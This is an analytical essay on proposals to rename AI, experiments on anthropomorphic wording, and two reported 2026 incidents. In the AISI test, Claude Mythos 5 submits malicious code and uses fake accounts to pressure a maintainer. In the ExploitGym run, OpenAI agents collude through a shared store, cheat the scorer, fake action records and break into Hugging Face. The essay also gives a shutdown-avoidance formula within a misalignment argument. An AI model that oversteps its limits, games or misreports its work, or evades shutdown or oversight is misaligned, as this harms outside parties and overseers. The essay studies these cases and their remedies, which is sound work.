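AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that AISI investigated in its own tests. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had been trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment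 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

In its reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. During long tasks, models periodically replace the text so far with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet.

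They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of evidence, or 225 per model, and counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16 additions. With about four additions, its answers to direct questions already described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 trials.

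Even 25 attacks out of 25 don't prove that the model would always attack. If the true rate were 90 percent, a run of 25 would still occur about 7 percent of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 25 to 3. A prohibition changed Mythos 5's behavior far more than evidence of harm did.

A broader experiment ran 100 invented scenarios several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it didn't.

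| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

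GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 would probably attack more often if attacking became easier. Kenton and colleagues' test is designed to detect this kind of difference, but the evidence here comes from the models' stated reasons. An experiment that removed the obstacles to attacking would provide better evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning". It gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

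By Summerfield and colleagues' standards, the replays are strong on counting and on varying one thing at a time. They also start from a real event rather than a story designed to provoke bad behavior. The case for motivated reasoning is weaker because the maintainer was always real, so the model's errors might reflect a general tendency to mistake real things for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues could test this with a scenario in which the model can finish its task only if the target is real. If the model then tended to conclude wrongly that the target was real, the term "motivated reasoning" would be justified.

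The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent rate may not show what it would do on the real internet.

### What "it only calculates" excludes

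Both formal tests concern what a system does when circumstances change, not how it works inside, so a calculation can pass them. The late o3 checkpoint consists entirely of arithmetic, yet whether it kept its promise depended on what it had learned about the reward. Calculation alone isn't enough to pass, since a pocket calculator gives the same answer whatever the consequences.

Simondon's claim that people fix a machine's goals in advance is only partly right about such a system. People chose what to reward, but the developers presumably didn't choose the model's aim of pleasing a grader even against their wishes. Simondon could still say that the model never examined and replaced that aim. Examining and replacing its own aims would be closer to what Stiegler meant by reason, but none of these experiments shows a system doing so.

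Accountability is a separate matter. Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and carry it out anyway, but so can people. Unlike them, it has no money to compensate the maintainer and no job or license to lose. These facts concern law and institutions, and they don't follow from the fact that it calculates. If neuroscientists discovered that brains only calculate, courts would presumably still hold people responsible.

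The critics can therefore accept that some machines pursue goals and still hold people responsible for the results. A dog that chases a cyclist is pursuing a goal, but the cyclist will still blame the owner. In AISI's test, people at the institute had turned on internet access, and people at Anthropic had trained the model.

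## Proposals to rename AI, and experiments on what names do

Many people besides Alombert want to replace the name "artificial intelligence", often for quite different reasons. Luc Julia, a French engineer who had worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri, wrote *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence* (2019) with Ondine Khayat. According to Lamoureux's (2026) review, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna defend the same slogan in *The AI Con* (2025). In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) announced that the privacy center she directs at Georgetown's law school would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist, suggested an acronym in 2019, and Giacomo (2019) tried to improve it in a mailing list discussion. In a conference talk, *From human intelligence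 to artificial smartness*, Kabbach (2024) wanted to replace only the word "intelligence".

| Proposer | Complaint | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | The term is hype, meant to attract investors to a mixed set of techniques | "Text extrusion machine", for chatbots |
| Georgetown center | The terms hide how products work and who makes them | A specific description each time |
| Stefano Quintarelli | The name invites comparison with people | "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences" (SALAMI) |
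| Luc Julia | The field has nothing to do with intelligence | "Augmented intelligence" |
| Alex Kabbach | People make mistakes, while engineers build machines to be correct | "Artificial smartness" |

### Why each of them objects

Julia sounds most like Alombert when he writes that computing is "still nothing more than computing", but he wants to protect the field. He thinks that wild promises and talk of robots taking over could bring on a third "AI winter", a period when funding is scarce, while Alombert worries about what the industry will do if it succeeds. His main evidence is that a machine needs about 100,000 pictures to recognize cats with 95 percent accuracy, whereas a child needs two. This shows that they learn differently, but a learner that needs more examples can still acquire the skill, as a slower pupil can still learn long division. Julia's substitute name would suit Stiegler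 because it credits a person together with a tool, but it is less suitable for an agent that works all night unsupervised.

Kabbach's reason is nearly the opposite of Alombert's complaint that language models drift toward the average. He objects that their makers won't settle for the average. He takes intelligence, in Turing's sense, to be ordinary human behavior, including bad spelling. He contrasts two nineteenth-century statisticians, Adolphe Quetelet, who treated the average as the ideal, and Francis Galton, who thought it mediocre. Engineers side with Galton, so in Kabbach's view they are building something smart rather than intelligent. He predicted that ChatGPT would not pass the Turing test because it was too good to seem human. GPT-4.5 passed a year later when it was given a persona to play, so the obstacle was easy to remove.

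Bender's objections are partly political. In the newsletter *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), she told scientists that they lend credibility to Elon Musk and DOGE, his cost-cutting project in the US government, whenever they call statistical modeling "AI". She also argues, in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of faces are separate systems, and she thinks a shared name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Neither Stiegler nor Alombert relies much on this argument. It was a good argument ten years ago, but it is weaker now that single models can do so many unrelated jobs.

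Like "storage", "text extrusion machine" leaves out the models' ability to produce something that wasn't in their training text. Extrusion only changes the shape of the plastic that goes in. Alombert's "automated writing" is a better name because it doesn't prejudge what the writing is worth.

Quintarelli's acronym works as a joke. "Will SALAMI take over the world?" sounds ridiculous, but so does "SALAMI has proved the local smoothing conjecture", which is true. Giacomo liked the acronym but found "learning" too anthropomorphic, so he proposed "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", although "aiming" is also anthropomorphic.

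The Georgetown center has the most useful proposal, because it replaces a name with whole sentences. Tucker doesn't want her staff to write that states "use AI" to check the identities of people who claim unemployment benefits. She wants them to write that states contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program. Unlike "automaton", this wording addresses Canguilhem's complaint about hidden decision-makers. Glessmer (2026), who writes about teaching, makes a similar but smaller change by saying "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that somebody is selling them.

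Tucker's last rule, which is harder to follow, is that the center should attribute agency to the people who build and use a technology, and never to the technology itself. Nobody at the UK AI Security Institute decided on Mythos 5's attack, so it would be false to call its staff the attackers.

### The premise they share

All of these people except perhaps Kabbach assume that words change what the public believes. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that humanlike descriptions promote misplaced trust and over-reliance. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured and deployed it. The worry goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked researchers who named part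 of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

More recently, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni extended the complaint about borrowed prestige to words such as "agent" and "hallucination", in an abstract that appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They call this "strategic polysemy", because a company can benefit from a word's everyday associations and fall back on its technical definition when someone objects.

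Tucker cites research by the FrameWorks Institute, which found that members of the public don't know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are. This is evidence that people are confused about AI, but not that the name caused the confusion. Testing whether it did requires giving different people different words for the same thing.

### Ten names for one system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments on what names do, with mostly British participants. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, with no further information. They rated their agreement with statements about it, such as that it has intentions or great capabilities, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

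In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker named Chris. Some read that an "algorithm", an "artificial intelligence" or a "manager", for example, assigned him to check a machine part in a factory. Others read that one of these evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. All participants rated their trust in the result from 1 to 7. The table gives average ratings for the terms that appeared in both experiments.

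| Term | Humanlike (1–5) | Competent (1–5) | Trust to evaluate Chris (1–7) | Trust to assign his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

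(The human manager scored 4.61 for evaluation and 5.38 for assigning work.)

The first column supports Alombert. People rated "automated system", the closest term to her "digital automaton", as less humanlike than "artificial intelligence" by 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But even "artificial intelligence" scored below the midpoint of 3, so on average people disagreed that it has a mind, beliefs or desires. The choice of term accounted for 14 percent of the variation in these answers.

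The competence column supports the critics less. Bender and Inie single out "artificial intelligence" as perhaps especially harmful because people associate it with more competence than "machine learning" or "sophisticated statistical model". Langer and colleagues found the same pattern, but "computer program" scored slightly higher than "artificial intelligence", and "computer" scored highest, at 4.23. A reformer who wanted to lower expectations would have to avoid those words too.

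For evaluating Chris, "artificial intelligence" earned the least trust of any term, although it should have earned the most if the name made people too trusting. It scored 1.19 points below "sophisticated statistical model", a gap of about one standard deviation, which is large for a change of wording. In the factory, the order of those two terms reversed. The later study *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) agrees with the Chris result, as its title indicates, but reports limited broader effects.

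Langer and colleagues also asked the first group to rate how well the system would do thirteen tasks compared with a human. No term produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence". The largest estimated difference was 0.14 points out of four, while changing the task from identifying faces to diagnosing mental illness lowered the rating by 1.73. People evidently have opinions about what machines are good at, and changing the name has little effect on those opinions.

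The choice of name can still affect research findings. An earlier study had found that people trusted a manager and an algorithm about equally to assign factory work. Langer and colleagues confirmed this when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but not when they called it an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". They suspect that a name has the most influence when people know nothing else about a system. Their participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and many would now have a particular chatbot in mind.

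### Invented products and an auctioned portrait

The critics object to verbs such as "knows" and "decides" as well as to the name. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested such verbs with 954 participants. Bender, one of the critics, was among the researchers, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias towards the industry's vocabulary.

They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used humanlike language, such as verbs of thinking or talking, and the other avoided it. Each choice was between one product with a humanlike pitch and its rival with a plain one. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one with the humanlike pitch 2,544 times and the one with the plain pitch 2,441 times.

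That is 51.0 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 49.6 to 52.4 percent if the choices were independent, so the true preference could be zero and is unlikely to be large. For the question of which product would give its users better output, the figure was 50.9 percent. Exceptions included recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which people leaned toward the humanlike pitches, and drones, for which they preferred the plain pitches in the first of two rounds. With so many comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance, although the result for personal assistants appeared in both rounds.

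Wording may shift responsibility more easily than trust. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues started from a portrait that an artists' collective made with an AI program and Christie's sold for more than $400,000. People who saw AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently among the program and the people involved. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how humanlike it seemed, and with it the division of credit.

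This is the best early evidence for the critics. However, "tool" and "agent" also indicate who did the work, and it is reasonable to give less credit to an artist who did less of it.

### The 2026 test

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a broader test with 815 Americans. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Each set of excerpts came in two versions. For example, one said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophic dangers from AI.

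The researchers measured thirteen opinions, including views on who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether it will do better than doctors and teachers. They analyzed the results using Bayes factors. A factor of 5 in favor of "no effect" means the results were five times as probable if the wording had no effect as they would be if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible.

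For both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on twelve of the thirteen opinions and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was less conclusive. It favored no effect on seven opinions, including those about the responsibility of developers, and weakly favored an effect on one, whether AI will match human teachers. It was inconclusive on the remaining five, including loss of control.

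The warnings had a much stronger effect. People who read them thought worse of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and trusted safety testing less (about 37). Afterward, they also described a conversation with a chatbot in more humanlike language. The whole task took participants 38 minutes on average, so an article that gives people a reason to change their opinions about AI can do so quickly.

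This comparison is weaker evidence about responsibility, because the warnings didn't change how much people blamed users or developers either. Hou and colleagues therefore haven't shown that their questions about blame could detect a shift. They also acknowledge that one sitting can't reveal the effect of years of exposure, and that even a small effect could matter across a population.

Another limit is that both groups mainly tested the language around the name. The plain text about language models still mentioned "today's AI boom", and Inie and colleagues gave some products names like AI Scan Guards. Langer and colleagues tested the name itself and found that it made a system seem somewhat more humanlike and, for a sensitive task, much less trustworthy.

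The early null result on trust has therefore held up, but the finding about credit for art has not carried over to people's general views about harm. Critics can still argue that words change attitudes slowly, but they would need a study that follows people for years to show it. So far, vocabulary appears to matter much less than they claim. An article about unpaid authors would probably do more to make the public worry about them than removing the word "learning" from an article on another subject.

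### Chatbots that say "I"

Some proposals concern what a chatbot calls itself, which its designers choose and users see in every conversation. Alombert and colleagues discuss a proposal by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci to make robots talk like robots. Alombert agrees, and would have chatbots avoid the first person singular, because speakers use "I" to refer to themselves and the word therefore suggests that someone is there. She thinks a chatbot that says "I am not a human" has already given that impression by saying "I".

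She fears that people will take their health, love lives and politics to an assistant that is available all day and never requires patience from them. She thinks we develop by dealing with other people who disagree with us and sometimes don't want to listen. She draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea that a security blanket helps a baby separate from its mother and form relationships. She calls companion chatbots "anti-transitional objects" because they lead users back to a state where nothing resists them.

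Experiments that change a system's design find larger and more consistent effects than those that change how it is described. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites one in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features, and another in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed a robot. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people who could adjust a chatbot's personality trusted automation more after using the chatbot than before. The researchers partly credit the chatbot's human qualities and warn of misplaced trust, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of those qualities from the effect of using a chatbot that works.

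Adding features doesn't always have this effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant with one function or three, with or without a short rationale. The extra functions made it seem more versatile, but neither the functions nor the rationale reliably affected the other judgments measured. People who found the assistant more humanlike also thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or honest. This is only a correlation, but it fits Alombert's concern about attachment better than the common worry that people overestimate what humanlike machines can do.

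Whether a chatbot calls itself "I" seems to matter less than whether it speaks aloud. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues tested 2,165 American adults with a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". People found it more humanlike and its information more accurate when it spoke its answers as well as displaying them. Saying "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts they tried.

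A chatbot could also follow Alombert's rule and still do what she fears. "This system recommends leaving him" contains no "I", but someone reading it alone at night may well take the advice. As she describes it, the danger depends more on the chatbot's constant availability and agreement than on its grammar.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws also require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The European Union's AI Act requires providers,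 from August 2, 2026, to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

None of these laws forbids a chatbot to say "I". They are based on the assumption that people who know they are talking to a machine will behave accordingly, but Alombert thinks that people become attached even when they know. A company could test this by randomly giving some new users a chatbot that never says "I" and others one that agrees with them less readily than usual. After several months, it could compare how often people in each group confide in the chatbot and see their friends.

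## What the choice of words changes in a risk assessment

Experiments on the general public leave out the people who assess AI risks for governments, insurers or companies. Alombert thinks the wrong words lead these people to misidentify what could go wrong. Her main example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They warned of a race to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control.

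Alombert objects that the letter's talk of minds misstates the problem, but this weakens the letter less than she suggests. If we replace "digital minds" with "digital automata", the complaint that nobody can predict or control them is unchanged, and so is the case for a pause. The signatories also asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take over all the jobs. They said unelected technology executives shouldn't make such decisions, and they called for rules on liability for the harm AI causes. Alombert shares most of these worries. Her objection applies better to their question about "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace us. That question describes a rival species, much like the mythical robot that Simondon attacked, and leaves out the companies that would do the replacing.

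### The risks Alombert lists instead

Alombert worries about the loss of skills, which she calls proletarianization. Stiegler took the term from Marx and used it for cases where a person's know-how passes into a machine and the person can't get it back. Factory machines did this to manual skills, and Alombert thinks chatbots are doing it to writing and speaking. In *Intelligence artificielle*, a 2024 newspaper article, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne cite studies in which London taxi drivers who used a map had a more developed hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in finding one's way, than those who used satellite navigation. How much the loss matters depends on whether anyone will need the skill when the machine fails. A hospital could find out by having staff work without the software for a day.

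She also expects culture to become more uniform, and mentions studies suggesting that scientists who draft articles with ChatGPT start using words typical of its output more often.

Distrust is a separate danger from disinformation, because people can only be deceived if they still believe things. In their conversation, Alombert and colleagues discuss what happens when everyone knows that any text or recording may be fake. Henri Verdier expects that within two or three years nobody will be able to use a video to prove anything in court, because the other side will say it was generated. He is probably too gloomy, since courts already deal with forged documents by asking who made them and who has had them since. But these checks cost money, and most people can't rely on a court to do them.

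Alombert also objects to a few companies owning the systems that write and recommend what people read. With France's National Digital Council, she worked on a proposal to require social networks to accept recommendation algorithms from other organizations. She considers general-purpose agents insecure and prefers small, specialized models, trained on controlled data, for tasks that people have decided together to automate.

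Nearly all of these harms could occur even if every system did exactly what its makers intended, so an assessor who looked only for machines that misbehave would miss them. Besnier and colleagues go further, arguing that talk of machines taking control distracts people from less visible dangers, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit. But American officials have pursued more than one kind of harm at a time. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and by early August fifteen other state attorneys general, or their colleagues, were asking the company about a break-in.

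Alombert's point about insecure agents is the closest match to that break-in, but the weakness she describes lets an outsider slip instructions to an agent, and no outsider was involved in July 2026.

### One break-in, described twice

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) agree on the main facts. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, the model must exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

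OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

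In the critics' vocabulary, one could describe the events as follows. OpenAI ran many copies of an automaton whose training had made high-scoring outputs more likely. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some had no permitted solution, so many copies kept issuing commands for a very long time. The copies shared a store, so text from one became input for others. Faults in the store let their commands reach the internet, and some of those commands broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had software that could have raised the alarm, but that software wasn't monitoring this test.

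The same events sound different in the vocabulary of agents. The agents wanted to pass the test, and many realized their tasks were impossible and tried to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag they needed. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others broke into Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. A few refused because they considered the attack unethical. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were worried about.

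Both descriptions are accurate if "wanted" and "believed" refer to what the agents did with information, not what they felt. OpenAI's technical report uses both. Its introduction calls the models' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test, while a later chapter warns of an "automated agent collective". The report's lessons for security and for alignment are in separate chapters, which correspond roughly to the columns below.

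| | Automata with faulty containment | Agents pursuing aims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes to look for | Impossible tasks, a shared store with a route to the internet, missing monitors, an alert that didn't stop the test | Training that rewarded cheating, a false belief about the scorer, readiness to follow other agents |
| Remedies | Separate the machines, cut network access, monitor every test, give staff clear rules for stopping one | Reward agents for stopping when a task is broken, teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions, test for the same aim elsewhere |
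| People answerable | Those who designed the test network, chose the safeguards and let the test continue | Those who designed the training and its graders, and those who judged the model safe enough to run |

Different people at OpenAI are accountable under each column, but the machines are not accountable under either. An assessor who used only one column would miss half the causes.

### What each description gets right

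OpenAI unintentionally tested the containment diagnosis in early July. The agents' activity had crashed the shared store, so the security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were again leaving one another messages by a different method.

If the hole in the container had been the whole problem, closing it should have ended the trouble. Someone who thought of the agents as pursuing an aim would have expected them to try another route, because the formal tests of agency check whether a system adjusts when its actions start to have different effects. A defender of the first description can reply that OpenAI should have removed the store altogether, as it later did in that research environment. That would have closed this route, but the best reason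 to remove the store is that one expects the agents to try again.

The main model was also trained while an earlier message board was in use, so training may have reinforced a habit of leaving notes. This would explain why the agents tried to communicate again, but it would not explain as easily why they changed the method.

The false belief about the scorer is another point in favor of the second description. Many agents already had the correct flag and kept working on the attack for days, which is puzzling if they were automatons simply carrying out the objective of finding it. This can be explained without the word "believed": the copies' input included a paper describing a check on how the flag was found, which made certain commands more likely than a description of a simpler scorer would have. That explanation is accurate, but "believed" is shorter, and it also suggests rerunning the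 test with a true description of the scorer to see whether the attack still happens. METR couldn't have tried this on the model chiefly responsible, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible.

The first description draws attention to the decisions people made. In late May, an internal team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool correctly raised an alert, and staff traced it to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the employees on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after any alert of the highest severity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

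OpenAI also found that its monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When it reran the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Developers can install either safeguard without a theory of what an agent wants.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them permitted. It counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and says that they "do not make a rogue AI". The count measures only how fast and persistently the agents worked, so evidence about their aims has to come from what they did when something changed.

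### A misalignment argument without minds

Alombert's objection to "digital minds" would be most damaging if the argument for worrying about misalignment depended on machines having minds. The table rewrites a common version of that argument, one premise at a time.

| With mental words | Without them |
|---|---|
| AI will become smarter than people. | On more and more tasks, systems will find actions that produce a given outcome more reliably than people can. |
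| It will want the wrong things. | Training favors actions that score well, and scores measure what developers intend imperfectly, so some systems will steer toward outcomes nobody intended. |
| It will want to survive and gain power. | Most outcomes are easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more access, so selecting plans that succeed will favor plans that secure both. |
| It will deceive people. | If overseers would block an outcome, plans that give them false information will succeed more often, and selection will favor those too. |
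| It will take over. | With enough access and enough copies, such systems could do damage that people can't reverse. |

The premise about survival is the one that sounds most in need of a mind, but simple arithmetic is enough. Let *s* be the chance that someone shuts the system down, *r* its chance of reaching the outcome if it keeps running, and *q* its chance if someone stops it. Its overall chance is

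$$P = (1-s)\,r + s\,q$$

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of reaching its outcome if it keeps running (*r*) and a 10 percent chance if it is shut down (*q*). If the chance of a shutdown (*s*) is 30 percent, the system reaches its outcome 59 percent of the time. A plan that cuts *s* to 5 percent raises this to 76.5 percent. The gain is always the reduction in *s* multiplied by *r* − *q*, whatever the outcome is and whether or not the system fears anything.

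If *r* and *q* are equal, though, a system gains nothing by avoiding a shutdown. Developers can try to make them equal by scoring the system as highly for stopping when it should as for finishing. OpenAI now does something like this, using graders that reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

The break-in fits the formula better than it fits a will to survive. Agents that had seen a flag by improper means called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next. They had little to gain by continuing, and some of them agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs but would give the others information. An assessor who expected every agent to try to survive would have been surprised. But the formula doesn't explain why they helped the others. METR thinks they had a general inclination to help their peers.

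About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research investigated the incident with two METR employees. He writes in a summary of their findings that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool the automatic scorer. This supports the premise about false information when the overseer is an automatic scorer, but it is much weaker evidence when the overseer is a person.

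The conclusion goes furthest beyond the evidence, since Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. But Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

The rewritten argument could fail if, for instance, the systems don't compare plans over a long enough period for the arithmetic to apply, or people never give them enough access. These are questions about capability, objectives, access and scale, and Alombert's objection to "digital minds" doesn't address any of them. As Russell argued, a system needs only competence to make a badly chosen objective dangerous.

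The rewriting replaces "smarter than people" with a list of tasks, so nobody has to rank machines and humans on a single scale. It also removes the idea of ill will, but has to keep the weaker idea that a system steers toward an outcome. None of the entries in the right-hand column depend on whether a machine can be wronged.

People who read what agents write can easily return to the question of moral status. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honor it. Another asked about the agents' welfare because their reasoning contained so much emotional language. Someone also thanked an agent for vetoing a plan to trick a stranger by email, though the same agent had found the credentials that made the break-in at Hugging Face possible. Whether AI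 systems can suffer is a serious question, but answering it wouldn't change the probability of another break-in.

### How European law defines an AI system

European legislators had to write a definition that courts could use, and they avoided the question of whether machines think. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Apart from the term "AI" itself, the definition doesn't mention intelligence.

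The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition explain that people may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behavior. A regulator can therefore attribute an objective to a system even if nobody wrote it down, much as an engineer does when she says that an agent is trying to pass a test.

The guidelines also exclude some software that people have long called AI, and give the example of a chess program that searches through moves and evaluates positions by a fixed method, without learning from data. A spam filter trained on old emails counts as an AI system, but a pocket calculator does not. This distinction is more useful than the word "automaton", which covers all three.

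For general-purpose models, the Act even treats the amount of calculation as evidence of risk. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company that provides the model bears the resulting duties.

The Act may still not apply to the break-in. It exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether a test that reached Hugging Face still qualifies, and deciding whether the model had a mind wouldn't help them settle that.

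### Whether "agent" lets the company off

Describing machines as agents could in principle move responsibility away from companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused. The Commission didn't propose it, but if it had become law, a manufacturer might have been able to argue that people should sue its robot instead.

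OpenAI's language after the break-in gives the critics some support. In a statement of July 21, quoted by Cyber Daily, the company first recalled that Hugging Face had contained "an AI agent that compromised their infrastructure". It added that it expected such incidents to become more common as capable models spread. This wording could describe events that nobody caused, and OpenAI identified the models as its own only in the next sentence. In August it wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack, but people had directed the test and let it continue in June.

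The officials who responded don't seem to have been confused about who was responsible. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the intrusion "by an OpenAI model or agent". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the model allegedly gained unauthorized access and that the states want to hold OpenAI accountable.

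California opened its own investigation. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier and had signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company. One was an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement applies regardless of what anyone calls OpenAI's models. Bonta also said he was watching whether the rest of the industry obeys state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

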